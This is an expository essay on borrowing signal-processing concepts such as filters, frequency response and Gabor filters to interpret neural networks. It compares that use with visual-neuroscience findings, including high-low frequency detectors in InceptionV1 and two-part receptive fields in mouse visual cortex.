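# Signal-processing and electrical-engineering concepts in the interpretation of neural networks

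## The borrowed concepts and how to judge them

Mechanistic interpretability studies the internal parts of a trained neural network to work out how the network computes its answers. Researchers in this field have borrowed many of their terms from signal processing and electrical engineering, such as filter, frequency, gain, modulation, noise cancelling and error correction. Engineers gave each term an exact meaning, usually a mathematical one, long before anyone applied it to a neural network. Judging whether a term keeps that meaning when applied to a network requires some knowledge of both fields, and the answer can differ from term to term.

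### The parts of a network

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another through a series of steps called layers. In a typical layer, each unit, or neuron, multiplies every incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. This is often the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Training sets the weights. An activation is the number, or list of numbers, that a part of the network produces for a given input, so activations vary with the input while a trained network's weights stay fixed.

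A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the presence of a curve in an image. Sometimes a single neuron responds to one property and little else, but often a neuron responds to several. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in the image network InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Researchers therefore usually take a feature to be a direction in the space of activations, meaning a particular weighted combination of neurons. A single neuron is the simplest case. The definition of a feature is still loose, because if any function of the input counts, then "car or cat" is as good a feature as "car". Olah raises this objection in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022) but does not settle on a replacement.

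Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running sum of vectors, called the residual stream, for each token position. Every layer takes its input from this sum and adds its output to it. The residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, according to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021).

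Attention heads copy information from one position to another. For each position j, a head computes a short vector v_j from the residual stream there. At the receiving position i it forms the weighted sum

r_i = Σ_j A_ij v_j

where the attention scores A_ij lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. A further matrix converts r_i into the vector that the head adds to the residual stream at i. If a head's scores at the word "it" are 0.9 for "dog" and 0.1 for "park", the head brings over mostly what it extracted at "dog". One set of weights determines the scores and another determines the content, and Elhage and colleagues treat the two as separate objects of study.

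Ablation means removing a part of a network, or overwriting its activations, to find out what depends on it. An ablation can show that changing a part changes the behaviour without showing what the part does. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calls the first causal relevance and the second causal role, and illustrates the difference with zebra finches. When experimenters briefly silence a certain song region in the bird's brain, singing breaks down at once, but after a permanent lesion of the region, the bird recovers its song. The sudden silencing also disrupts circuits downstream, so the immediate loss of song is a poor guide to what the region itself contributes.

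### Signals and filters

A signal is a quantity that varies over time or space, such as the air pressure at a microphone or the brightness along a row of pixels. Sampled at regular intervals, it is just a series of numbers. Noise is unwanted variation mixed in with it. A linear filter replaces each value with a fixed weighted sum of nearby values, and the three-point moving average is about the simplest useful one: it gives weight 1/3 to the value itself and to each of its two neighbours. Take the series

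3, 3, 9, 3, 3, 3

and ignore the two ends, which lack a neighbour. The filter gives

5, 5, 5, 3

The filter has turned a single jump of 6 into three jumps of 2. This is an improvement if the 9 was a fault in the microphone but damage if it was the message, and we can't tell which from the numbers alone.

The moving average treats every position alike, which makes it time-invariant (for images, shift-invariant). Linearity and time-invariance together have a consequence on which most of signal processing rests: when the input is a regular wave, the output is a wave of the same frequency, changed at most in size and timing. Frequency here means the number of cycles per unit of time or distance. For the wave cos(ωn), where n counts positions and ω is the frequency in radians per step, the moving average works out as

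[cos(ω(n−1)) + cos(ωn) + cos(ω(n+1))] / 3 = [(1 + 2 cos ω) / 3] · cos(ωn)

The factor in front of the wave is the filter's gain at that frequency, the number by which the filter multiplies the wave. The gain is 1 for a constant series and 2/3 for a wave that repeats every six steps. A wave that repeats every three steps disappears, and one that alternates at every step comes out inverted and a third as large. The gains and any timing shifts across all frequencies make up the frequency response. Because the moving average preserves slow variation and weakens fast variation, engineers call it a low-pass filter.

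A ReLU doesn't fit this picture. Given the alternating series 1, −1, 1, −1, it outputs 1, 0, 1, 0, which is a constant 1/2, absent from the input, plus an alternation between 1/2 and −1/2. A system that creates new frequencies has no frequency response in the engineer's sense, because one gain per frequency can't describe what it does.

### How the words reached neural networks

Neuroscientists were the first to borrow the concept of a filter, during the twentieth century. Physiologists who recorded from single cells in the visual system found that each cell responds to light in only a small patch of the visual field, its receptive field. Light at some points in the patch raises the cell's firing rate, and light at others lowers it. Writing these effects as positive and negative weights gives a linear filter, which only approximates the cell's response because a cell cannot fire at a negative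 rate. The physiologists also plotted tuning curves, graphs of a cell's response against one property of the stimulus, such as the angle of a bar. Engineers do much the same when they measure an amplifier's output at one frequency after another.

Mechanistic interpretability began with image networks, as *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) recounts, and it adopted these tools largely unchanged. In the "circuits" project that *Zoom In* introduced, Olah and colleagues offered seven arguments that certain neurons detect curves. They credit three of these to visual neuroscience: collecting the natural images that most excite a neuron, testing it on synthetic images, and plotting its tuning. They also used the language of filters. They treated it as common knowledge that the first layer of an image network learns Gabor filters, small patches of wave named after the electrical engineer Dennis Gabor,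 and they catalogued one unexpected family of neurons as "high-low frequency detectors".

Some concepts also came from brain imaging. To test whether a layer's activations contain some piece of information, researchers train a simple linear classifier, called a linear probe, on them. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes the method as essentially equivalent to multi-voxel pattern analysis, which neuroscientists had already been using on brain scans. Researchers also repeated some of neuroscience's mistakes. Hu and colleagues point out that neuroscientists spent decades moving from single selective cells to whole populations as their unit of explanation, and that researchers on image networks then followed the same path, first cataloguing selective neurons and later finding that selectivity poorly predicts a neuron's importance.

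Vocabulary for interpreting neural networks can also come from computer programming. Olah compares the work to reverse-engineering a compiled program whose source code is missing. The weights correspond to the program's binary code, the architecture to the processor that runs it, the activations to memory, and a neuron or feature direction to a variable. The choice of vocabulary affects what people look for. Someone who thinks of a curve detector as a filter will want its frequency response, while someone who thinks of it as a variable will ask which later operations use it. In Olah's analogy, finding the variables is arguably the central task, and frequency has little role.

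Engineering concepts had been carelessly applied to other fields once before. Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Labs, founded information theory in 1948 as a theory of transmitting messages over noisy channels. By the mid-1950s people were applying it to birdsong, and in 1955 Louis de Rosa, who chaired the radio engineers' professional group on information theory, asked in its newsletter whether the group should extend its interests to management, biology, psychology and linguistics. Shannon replied in 1956 with "The Bandwagon", most of which appears in the biographical chapter *TMI*. He expected many of the concepts to prove useful elsewhere, but wrote that establishing such uses was "not a trivial matter of translating words to a new domain" and required "the slow tedious process of hypothesis and experimental verification".

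### Labels, exact correspondences and tested predictions

Shannon's warning is easier to agree with than to apply to a particular case. As *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) observes, interpretability researchers do not yet share a formal definition of a "mechanistic description", so they have no ready-made standard for judging borrowed concepts. A workable approach is to grade each concept by what it contributes.

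The lowest grade of borrowed concept is the label, such as "residual stream". McCormick (2025) explains the same running sum as an assembly line on which each module adjusts the vector as it passes, and Elhage and colleagues also think of it as a communication channel. A reader can swap one of these descriptions for another without changing any expected measurement. Labels are still useful for teaching, and *Analogical Reasoning as an Inference Scheme* lists this function of analogy separately from its use in suggesting or supporting new claims. But labels can mislead when people treat them as findings. In 1976 the AI researcher Drew McDermott criticised "wishful mnemonics", the habit of naming a piece of code after what one hopes it does and then believing the name. Dr. Dobb's later revisited this mistake for programmers. An attention head called a noise filter may not filter noise, just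 as a procedure called UNDERSTAND may not understand anything. Visualisations can mislead in the same way. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) relays a criticism by Leavitt and Morcos that attention heatmaps and similar visualisations often build intuition without providing a claim that an experiment could refute.

A correspondence is exact when the concept's mathematics applies to the network and the assumptions behind that mathematics hold. A one-dimensional convolutional layer slides a short set of weights along a series and computes a weighted sum at each position. Those weights are what engineers call a finite impulse response filter, a filter of limited length. *Decoding non-invasive brain activity with novel deep-learning approaches* (2025) computes their frequency response in the standard way, with a discrete Fourier transform. The three-point moving average is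 such a layer with three equal weights.

The correspondence holds for the weighted sum and stops at the ReLU that follows. Wang, Gaa and colleagues (2026), in *The Neural Echo*, work out what remains beyond that point. For one fixed input, a ReLU acts like a matrix with a 1 on the diagonal wherever the incoming number is positive and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying the matrices of all the layers together turns the whole network, for that input f, into a single matrix and an offset:

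u = S(f) f + b

Column i of S shows where the value of input pixel i ends up. It is a local version of the impulse response, the output a filter gives to an isolated 1. Row i shows which input pixels contributed to output pixel i. The equation is exact, but S depends on f, so a different image gives a different matrix. A deep network therefore has as many filters as it has patterns of active and inactive units, and any description of its filter has to specify the input.

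An exact correspondence may also be uninformative. Computing a convolutional layer's output from its frequency response gives the same numbers as computing it directly from the weights, so no experiment could favour one description over the other. An experiment can, however, test an added claim that could be false, such as that a network's answers depend only on slow variation in its input. If that is true, removing the fast variation should leave the answers unchanged.

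A borrowed concept earns the highest grade when it leads to a prediction that rival descriptions do not make and somebody has tested that prediction. Hu and colleagues give an example from the brain, where the borrowed concept is redundancy, which in engineering means providing a spare. While a mouse waits to make a movement, cells in a motor area of both hemispheres show activity that predicts which movement it will make. Each hemisphere might sustain this activity alone, the two might hold it redundantly, or each might need the other. When Li and colleagues (2016) briefly silenced one side, the activity there deviated from its normal pattern but recovered quickly once the silencing ended. When they silenced both sides, the activity had not recovered by the end of the waiting period. If each hemisphere depended only on its own uninterrupted activity, leaving the other side intact should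 have made no difference. Together, these results support the idea that the hemispheres work as two coupled and partly redundant modules, either of which can restore the other.

Artificial networks permit more direct tests, because researchers can edit any weight. Olah and colleagues argue that someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of such an edit. They report that when they set all the weights of a curve-detecting circuit by hand, its neurons behaved much like the learned ones. This test is demanding, but it covers a very small part of the network. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* is less encouraging about interpretability in general. It argues that a falsifiable claim needs a stable causal unit, predictable effects of intervention and clear criteria for failure, and that current causal interpretations face structural limitations in meeting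 these requirements. Researchers can also check a method by trying it on a system that people already understand completely, as some neuroscientists have done with a microprocessor.

### How an analogy leads to discovery, and how it misleads

A concept can begin as a label and end as a tested prediction, a process the philosopher Mary Hesse described in the 1960s. Her standard example, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* presents it, compares gas molecules with billiard balls. Both have mass, and such shared properties make up the positive analogy. Billiard balls have colours and molecules do not, so colour belongs to the negative analogy. The neutral analogy consists of properties that might be shared but have not yet been checked. It is the part that is useful for research, because experiments can test each of these properties.

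In the comparison between a convolutional network and an engineer's filter, the positive analogy is that both apply the same weighted sum at every position. The negative analogy includes the ReLU, which the filter lacks, and the fact that no engineer chose the network's weights to meet a specification. Whether the frequencies that a layer passes or blocks affect the network's final answer is part of the neutral analogy until somebody tests it.

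Benjamin Franklin's reasoning about lightning is a good example of the procedure. In 1749 he listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, including the colour of the light, the crooked path, the noise and conduction by metals. He knew that metal points attract the laboratory fluid but not whether they attract lightning, so he asked for an experiment to find out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* uses the case to argue against one of Hesse's rules, that a good analogical argument must rest on known causal relations, since Franklin had only a list of properties that occurred together.

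Neutral items can also turn out to be negative. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in Hesse's terms: Bohr's model of the atom worked for hydrogen but failed for atoms with more than one electron. Some nineteenth-century physicists thought of atoms as tuning forks and searched their spectral lines for the frequency patterns of a harmonic oscillator. The analogy guided research for many years, until quantum theory explained the lines in an entirely different way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a misleading analogy can also become entrenched, because researchers go on to produce data that fit it. This danger is especially serious with frequencies, because any finite list of numbers has a Fourier transform. A researcher who transforms a list of activations will always find frequencies in it, so finding them is not evidence that the network uses them.

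Hesse also required a material analogy, a similarity between observable properties. Taken strictly, this would rule out nearly every comparison between networks and electronics, which share a good deal of mathematics but few observable properties. Critics reply that purely formal analogies, in which two systems obey equations of the same form, have been very productive in physics. They seem right, but a shared form alone is little reason to expect further similarities. "Has the same colour as" and "is congruent with" are relations of the same logical type, but the fact that white swans flock together is no reason to think that congruent line segments do. Hesse's third requirement, that no essential property of the source be among the known differences, is more useful here. Linearity is essential to the idea of a frequency response, and ReLUs are nonlinear, so a claim about the frequency response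 of a whole network with ReLUs fails this requirement unless it is restricted to one input or to small changes around it.

The differences also deserve study for their own sake. *The Technology of Analogical Models* (2022) argues this against Hesse, using the work of the economist Irving Fisher, whose models of money drew partly on the negative properties of the analogies behind them. In an example from neural networks, Wang and colleagues compared a denoising network with the bilateral filter, a hand-designed method that averages pixels that are close together and similar in grey value. They chose it over a fixed filter because it adapts to the image, as their matrix does. They trained a 17-layer network on black-and-white image patches and ran it on a noisy test image 32 pixels square. The echo they display weights pixels by the same two criteria as the bilateral filter, which is suggestive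 but comes from one simple image. The network's mean squared error was 2.08, against 15.46 for a tuned bilateral filter, so its resemblance to the filter does not explain a large part of what makes it good at the task.

James Clerk Maxwell, who used physical analogies in his own work, wanted a method that would give the mind a clear physical conception without committing it to the theory it came from. Otherwise, he wrote, the investigator risks being "carried beyond the truth by a favourite hypothesis" (quoted in Howard, 2012, *Maxwell, Hertz, and Boltzmann on Models*).

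### Describing a network and designing one

Papers with titles about filters and neural networks cover two different kinds of work. In some, researchers examine a network trained in the usual way to see whether it contains a filter. In others, they build a filter into a new architecture and test whether the architecture performs better.

*HamVision* (2026), a design for analysing medical images, belongs to the second kind. Its network contains a bank of oscillators. Each oscillator has a stiffness k, which training adjusts, and responds most strongly near the frequency √k. The bank splits its input into frequency channels because the designers chose equations that do so. *Deep Edge Filter* (2025) likewise adds a hand-made filtering layer to networks. Its survey of earlier work includes a Fourier convolutional network, which saves computing time by performing its convolutions in the frequency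 domain. Multiplying frequency components gives the same result as sliding the weights along the image, except at the edges, so the saving has no bearing on what training puts into the weights.

Success with such a design shows that the device is useful for the task, but not that an ordinary network had learned the same solution. Sometimes it suggests the opposite. *Graph Signal Processing Meets Mamba2* (2026) measures the frequency responses of Mamba2, an existing architecture for processing sequences, and finds low-pass filters that are nearly identical from layer to layer. It also introduces a new design, HADES, a bank of filters with more varied responses, including high-frequency ones. If that variety makes HADES perform better, it is because ordinary Mamba2 lacked it. Even when a network has a built-in filter bank, its output may depend little on the filters, since training can bring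 the weights that follow a filter close to zero.

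## Filters and spatial frequency in image networks

Convolutional image networks are designed to filter their input, and training determines which filters they use. Calling such a network a bank of filters is therefore partly true by design and partly a claim about what training produced, and only the second part needs evidence.

### Spatial frequency and the Gabor filter

Spatial frequency is the number of light-dark cycles per unit of distance. The natural unit in a digital image is the pixel, but vision researchers prefer the degree of visual angle because the eye responds to the size of the image on the retina. A striped pattern that repeats four times within one degree has a spatial frequency of 4 cycles per degree, whatever its size on the screen. Gravel and fur contain a lot of high-frequency variation, and an out-of-focus background contains very little.

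A pure sine wave fills the whole image, so measuring its strength gives no information about where anything is. The Gabor filter is a compromise between measuring frequency and measuring position. Its weights form a sinusoid under a bell curve:

g(x, y) = exp(−(x′² + γ²y′²) / 2σ²) · cos(2πf x′ + φ)

x′ = x cos θ + y sin θ,  y′ = −x sin θ + y cos θ

The angle θ sets the filter's orientation, and f sets its preferred frequency. The width of the bell is σ, and γ controls how elongated the bell is. The phase φ determines where the stripes fall under the bell. With φ = 0, a positive stripe sits in the middle with a negative stripe on each side, so the filter responds well to a bright bar. With φ = 90°, one half is positive and the other negative, so the filter responds well to an edge.

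The frequency response of this filter, measured across its stripes, is also a bell curve, centred on f (with a mirror image at −f) with a standard deviation of 1/(2πσ). A filter with f = 4 cycles per degree and σ = 0.25 degrees responds mostly to frequencies within about 0.64 cycles per degree of 4. Halving σ locates the pattern twice as precisely but doubles the spread of frequencies, so no choice of σ makes the filter precise in both position and frequency.

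In the first layer of a convolutional network, channel k has the following activation at position p:

a_k(p) = ReLU( Σ_q w_k(q) · x(p + q) + b_k )

The sum is a linear, shift-invariant filter of the pixels x, with weights w_k. Many networks compute it only at every second or fourth pixel, which breaks exact shift-invariance and can cause aliasing. The first layer of VGG-19, a widely used image classifier, has 64 such channels and so contains a bank of 64 filters, whether the weights are trained or random. People learned only by looking at trained networks that training turns many of these filters into something close to Gabor filters.

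The second layer also computes weighted sums, but of activations that have passed through a ReLU. Suppose two first-layer channels have opposite weights, w and −w, and a second-layer unit adds their activations. If the first filter's output is r, the unit computes ReLU(r) + ReLU(−r), which is |r|. It responds equally to a bright bar on a dark background and a dark bar on a bright one. A linear filter would have to give these two images opposite outputs, so no set of pixel weights can reproduce the unit. Beyond the first layer, a unit is a linear filter of the previous layer's activations. It can be described as a linear filter of the pixels only for one image at a time, as in Wang and colleagues' echoes.

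### Edges or Fourier components

Neuroscientists argued for decades over a similar description of cells in the primary visual cortex (V1), the first stage of visual processing in the cortex. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found that many V1 cells respond to edges at a preferred orientation. They divided these cells into simple cells, which are sensitive to the exact position of the edge, and complex cells, which tolerate shifts (Kindel, Christensen and Zylberberg, 2019, *Using deep learning to probe the neural code for images*). On this account, V1 breaks a scene into edges and bars.

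The rival account came from Fourier analysis, which treats any pattern as a sum of sine waves. Campbell and Robson (1968), in *Application of Fourier Analysis to the Visibility of Gratings*, tested it on human vision, using themselves as subjects. They displayed striped gratings on a cathode-ray tube and adjusted the contrast until they could barely see the stripes. A grating with abrupt stripes, a square wave, is the sum

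(4/π) · [ sin(2πfx) + (1/3) sin(2π·3fx) + (1/5) sin(2π·5fx) + … ]

The first term is the fundamental and the others are harmonics. Human sensitivity falls steeply above about 3 cycles per degree, so near the threshold of visibility the harmonics of a fine square-wave grating should be too faint to affect detection. The fundamental is 4/π, or 1.273, times as strong as a sine-wave grating of equal contrast. If the visual system detects the fundamental, the sine wave should therefore need 1.273 times as much contrast as the square wave to become visible. The measured ratio for one subject was 1.280, with a standard error of 0.025. A visual system that registered only the difference between the brightest and darkest parts would have needed the same contrast for both gratings.

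Campbell and Robson then asked when a square-wave grating begins to look different from a sine-wave grating. If separate mechanisms detect separate frequencies, a square wave should look like a sine wave until its third harmonic, which has three times the frequency and a third of the strength, reaches its own threshold. They shifted the sine-wave thresholds by a factor of three in both frequency and contrast, and the result closely fitted the contrasts at which the subject could tell the gratings apart. At 8 cycles per degree, the subject could tell them apart at about 40 times the contrast needed to see a grating.

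Below about 0.8 cycles per degree, square waves were much easier to see than the 4/π rule predicts. The theory can explain this because the eye is far more sensitive at the frequency of such a coarse grating's third harmonic than at that of its fundamental, so it can detect the harmonic first. Campbell and Robson concluded that the nervous system contains independent, linear mechanisms, each sensitive to a limited range of frequencies. The concept they borrowed from engineering made numerical predictions that passed their tests. However, the tests used patterns at or near the limit of visibility, and many nonlinear systems behave almost linearly when the signal is that small.

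Both accounts could explain why a V1 cell responds to a grating, since a grating has edges and Fourier components at the same orientation. A checkerboard separates them. If each check has side a, the pattern is a square wave in x multiplied by a square wave in y, and the strongest part of the product is

sin(πx/a) · sin(πy/a) = ½ [ cos(π(x − y)/a) − cos(π(x + y)/a) ]

A checkerboard's strongest Fourier components are two diagonal gratings, each at 45° to the edges of the checks. None of the weaker components is parallel to the edges either. A cell that prefers vertical stripes should therefore respond best to an upright checkerboard if it detects edges, but to one turned by 45° if it responds to Fourier components. The two accounts also predict different best check sizes, because the diagonal gratings in a board with checks of width a have a frequency of 0.71/a, while plain stripes of width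 a have a frequency of 0.5/a.

De Valois, De Valois and Yund ran this test with checkerboards in 1979 on cells in the visual cortex of cats and monkeys. The cells' preferred orientations shifted by 45°, as the Fourier account predicts. When the checks are twice as long as they are wide, the edges still meet at right angles, but the main Fourier components lie about 27° from the long edges. The cells followed the components again. Their preferred check sizes also matched the frequency of the components.

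This result was clear evidence against edge detectors in the everyday sense, cells that fire whenever an edge of the right orientation appears. It was weaker evidence against Hubel and Wiesel's maps of receptive fields. Along any vertical line in an upright checkerboard, the edge changes from light-dark to dark-light at every check, so the opposite contributions cancel in a cell whose receptive field is several checks long. Anyone who treated the map as a linear filter would therefore have predicted the 45° shift without using Fourier components.

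A linear cell's receptive-field profile and its frequency tuning are two descriptions of the same filter. Movshon, Thompson and Tolhurst tested this equivalence in cats in *Spatial Summation in the Receptive Fields of Simple Cells* and found that simple cells' profiles agreed with those predicted from their frequency tuning. De Valois, Albrecht and Thorell (1982) measured the frequency tuning of macaque cells and likewise concluded that two-dimensional spatial filters describe the cells best. The Gabor formula fits these findings well because the same filter is a local frequency analyser and, depending on its phase φ, a template for a bar or an edge.

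### How much of visual cortex linear filters explain

The standard filter model of a neuron predicts its firing as σ(wᵀx), where x is the stimulus, w the receptive field and σ a simple nonlinear function. *Structured random receptive fields enable informative sensory encodings* (Pandey, Pachitariu and colleagues, 2022) notes that this linear-nonlinear model is also the most common form of artificial neuron. The model performs reasonably well on gratings but poorly on natural images.

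In *Deep convolutional models improve predictions of macaque V1 responses to natural images*, Cadena, Denfield and colleagues (2019) showed two awake macaques 1,450 natural images, and textures derived from them, and modelled the responses of 166 V1 neurons. A neuron's response varies even when the same image is repeated, so they scored each model by the share of explainable variance it captured, meaning the variance that depends on the image. The linear-nonlinear model captured only 16.3%.

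They also tested a bank of Gabor filters with an energy term, which squares the outputs of two Gabor filters that differ by 90° in phase and adds the results. If the outputs to a grating are A cos φ and A sin φ, the sum is A² wherever the stripes fall, which is how a complex cell behaves. This model captured 45.6%. A weighted sum of Gabor filters is still a linear filter, so the squaring probably accounts for most of the improvement.

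Deep networks did somewhat better still. Cadena and colleagues trained one on the neural recordings and used another, VGG-19, that had already been trained to classify photographs. They argued that neuroscientists needed to revise the view of V1 as a Gabor filter bank, because their best models required at least four nonlinear steps. Du, Núñez-Ochoa and colleagues reanalysed the same macaque recordings in *A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons* (2025) and found that two convolutional layers predicted the responses as well as four. They also recorded from mice and modelled 14,504 neurons that responded reliably. The table gives the average share of explainable variance that each model captured.

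| Model | Macaque, Cadena and colleagues | Same macaque data, Du and colleagues | Mouse, Du and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear filter and nonlinearity | 16.3% | – | 31% |
| Gabor filters with energy terms | 45.6% | – | – |
| Convolutional network, 1 layer | 34.5% | – | 61% |
| Convolutional network, 2 layers | – | 56% | 71% |
| Convolutional network, 3 layers | 49.8% | – | 73% |
| Convolutional network, 4 layers | – | 56% | 73% |
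| VGG-19, fifth layer | 51.6% | – | – |

The mouse and macaque figures come from different recording methods and very different numbers of images, so comparisons are safer within a column than across species. In both species, a single linear filter does far worse than a model with a second stage, though that model's first stage still consists of linear filters. Du and colleagues could shrink the first layer to 16 filters with little loss, and these were Gabor-like or had a centre and a surround of opposite sign. The second layer had to stay large, at 320 channels, to model the whole population of neurons. When they fitted each neuron separately, the model needed only about 32 second-layer channels in the mouse and 7 in the macaque.

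Kindel and colleagues reached a similar result with other macaque recordings. Their network predicted the firing of 355 neurons with an average correlation of 0.556, where 1 is the best the neurons' own variability allows. It was far more accurate than a linear-nonlinear model and also more accurate than a model built on wavelets, which are localised waves much like Gabor filters. Two convolutional layers again worked best. The network also accurately predicted the firing of cells with no preferred orientation, for which descriptions in terms of edges or oriented filters are least useful.

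### High-low frequency detectors

The most thoroughly described use of spatial frequency inside an artificial network comes from the "circuits" project on InceptionV1. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (Schubert, Voss et al., 2021) describes fifteen neurons in layer mixed3a, about a third of the way through the network, that respond to fine detail on one side of their receptive field and slow variation on the other. The researchers had not expected such neurons. Curve detectors were already known from animal brains, but nobody had proposed high-low frequency detectors on that basis.

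They first generated images by starting from random noise and adjusting the pixels to excite one neuron as strongly as possible. For all fifteen neurons, this produced fine texture beside a smooth region. When they generated a varied set of images, every one still had this contrast in frequency. The photographs that most excited one of the neurons often showed a sharp, textured object against a blurred background, such as the lattice of a microphone or the small feathers on a hummingbird's head.

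In other photographs from the set, the same neuron fired at the line between the brushed metal and the shiny screen of an MP3 player, which are parts of one object, and at the text of a watermark. These neurons respond to a change in frequency whether or not an object ends there, so it would be wrong to label them object-boundary detectors from the first few photographs.

To test the frequency description, Schubert and colleagues made artificial images with a fine pattern in one half and a coarser pattern in the other. They recorded each neuron's response as they rotated the images and varied the ratio of the two frequencies. Each neuron preferred a limited range of orientations, and together the neurons covered the full 360°. The range is 360° rather than 180° because half a turn swaps the fine and coarse sides, whereas an ordinary line looks the same after half a turn. These responses can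 show that frequency contrast is enough to excite the neurons, but not that nothing else would, so the photographs and generated images matter as well.

The researchers then considered two ways the network might build these neurons. Earlier layers might already contain cruder versions, each with its own orientation, that mixed3a refines, just as late curve detectors develop from early ones. Or the earlier neurons might respond to fine or smooth texture at any orientation, and the orientation might come from where mixed3a detects each kind of texture.

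The weights favour the second possibility. The neurons that feed a high-low frequency detector from the layer below fall into two groups, and the same two groups feed every detector. One group responds to fine texture in general and the other to smooth texture. Schubert and colleagues checked this grouping with non-negative matrix factorisation, a method that approximates a large table of weights by a few simpler patterns. Each pattern here consists of a list of contributing neurons, with positive weights only, and a map of where they excite or inhibit the detector. The method produced one high-frequency and one low-frequency factor, with maps that are nearly mirror images. In simplified form, a detector computes

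ReLU( Σ_p s(p) · [ H(p) − L(p) ] )

where H(p) and L(p) are the activity of the two factors at position p, and s(p) is positive on one side of the detector and negative on the other.

A description of this kind also predicts that the factors should respond to frequency but not to orientation. The researchers tested this with single-frequency images. Orientation had little effect on either factor, and one responded to low frequencies while the other responded to high frequencies.

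Schubert and colleagues could only suggest why the detectors seem to use one contributing neuron as a plain high-frequency signal, even though that neuron already had a spatial structure of its own. InceptionV1 routes the connections into mixed3a through a narrow intermediate step, which may have made the two factors look cleaner than they otherwise would. The narrow step can't be the whole explanation, because the researchers found similar factors in networks without it.

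High-low frequency detectors are nonlinear, and they depend on H and L being activations that have already passed through ReLUs. In a patch of fine stripes, the light and dark areas nearly cancel, so a linear filter with a broad positive region would register almost nothing. If a linear filter were fine enough to match the stripes, its output would change sign whenever they moved by half a cycle. The detector can compare one side with the other only because the ReLUs in the earlier layers remove the sign, leaving a measure of how much fine texture is present. Because of this nonlinearity, the detectors have no frequency response in the engineering sense, although they do have a tuning curve for frequency.

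In the next layer, mixed3b, the high-low frequency detectors contribute mainly to neurons that respond to the boundaries of objects. Of the twenty neurons with the strongest connections to them, eight take part in some form of boundary detection. These eight combine several clues, including ordinary edges and differences in colour. They usually respond regardless of which side has the finer texture, so a neuron that detects vertical boundaries is excited both by detectors for finer texture on the left and by detectors for finer texture on the right. High-low frequency detectors can also inhibit neurons that respond to unbroken surfaces. These findings come from reading the weights. Removing the fifteen detectors and measuring how much worse the boundary neurons perform would have given more direct evidence of their importance.

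Schubert and colleagues found similar neurons in three other classifiers: AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50. In all three, the neurons are between 29% and 33% of the way through the network and include a family that covers all orientations. They also found possible examples in a version of AlexNet trained on photographs of places. In Cadena and colleagues' comparison, the layer of VGG-19 that best predicted macaque V1 was the fifth of sixteen, 31% of the way through. This agreement in depth doesn't mean much, because the best layer changed when Cadena and colleagues rescaled the images.

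### Two-part receptive fields in the mouse

Schubert and colleagues suggested that frequency detection might also be common in natural vision. Five years later, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) described cells in mouse V1 that look much like the artificial detectors, in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*.

On the first day, the neuroscientists showed 5,100 photographs to an awake mouse and recorded thousands of V1 neurons by two-photon imaging, which makes active cells visible under a microscope. Overnight, they trained convolutional networks to predict each neuron's response to any image. Across 33,714 neurons from 14 mice, the median correlation between predicted and recorded responses was 0.71, after allowing for noise. They then used the trained networks as a "digital twin" to find the image that most excites each neuron. For each neuron,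 they also found 20 images that were as different from one another as possible but were each predicted to produce at least 85% of the maximum response. On the second day, they showed these images to the same neurons in the same mouse.

The twenty images show what variation a neuron tolerates. For some neurons, the images were nearly identical, as for a simple cell. For a small number, they were striped patches that differed only in phase, as for a complex cell. Many neurons showed a new property, which Ding and colleagues call bipartite invariance. One part of the receptive field required a fixed pattern, while the other accepted any crop from a particular texture.

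The twenty images produced on average 75% of the response to the best image in 500 neurons from eight living mice, a little below the predicted 85%. The neuroscientists also tested control images that were closer to the best image, pixel by pixel, than any of the twenty. Randomly altered versions of the best image produced only 55% of the response to the twenty, and similar-looking natural images produced 63%. The neurons therefore tolerate specific changes to the best image, rather than any change that keeps it similar.

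To test the two-part description, they built images with a fixed pattern in one part and random crops of texture in the other. In living mice, these images produced 86% of the response that the original twenty did, while images made entirely of texture produced 31%. Most of the neurons in these experiments were unusually tolerant according to the model, but a random selection of reliable and well-predicted neurons gave similar results.

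In about 77% of neurons the texture part preferred a higher spatial frequency than the fixed part, and in about 5% a lower one. Simulated simple and complex cells showed hardly any difference between the two parts. Ding and colleagues therefore proposed that the neurons are sensitive to boundaries between regions of different frequency, and tested this on photographs of birds in which people had marked each bird's outline. They filled the bird and the background with different striped patterns and searched for the crop that most excited each of 1,200 neurons. For 99.1% of the neurons, the best crop contained a boundary. The patterns on either side differed in frequency alone for 39.2% of the neurons, in orientation alone for 21.6%, and in both for 38.3%. Most simulated simple and complex cells preferred a crop with a single pattern.

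The same test showed that the texture part of the receptive field tends to line up with the high-frequency region, whether that region is the bird or the background. The artificial detectors behave the same way with the MP3 player. A cell that responds to a change in frequency will often fire at the edge of an object, because objects in focus usually have finer texture than their background, but it can also fire at a frequency change where there is no object.

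The boundary tests took place only in the digital twin, and no mouse saw the striped birds. The twin predicted the responses to its own synthetic images well, which is a reason to trust it. But it is also a convolutional network, so some of the resemblance to other convolutional networks could come from the model itself. However, the neuroscientists obtained similar synthetic images with a different network architecture, and experiments in the animals supported the two-part structure.

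Ding and colleagues present their hypothesis about frequency boundaries as a consequence of their own measurements, and they did not set out to test the suggestion made in 2021. They mention the artificial detectors only in the discussion, where they describe a close parallel and suggest that brains and artificial networks may both use this feature to detect boundaries. The mouse study therefore matches the earlier conjecture independently. This is valuable because a search designed to find high-low frequency detectors might have found them too easily. But the conjecture did not name a species or brain area, and it is hard to think of a result in mice that would have refuted it.

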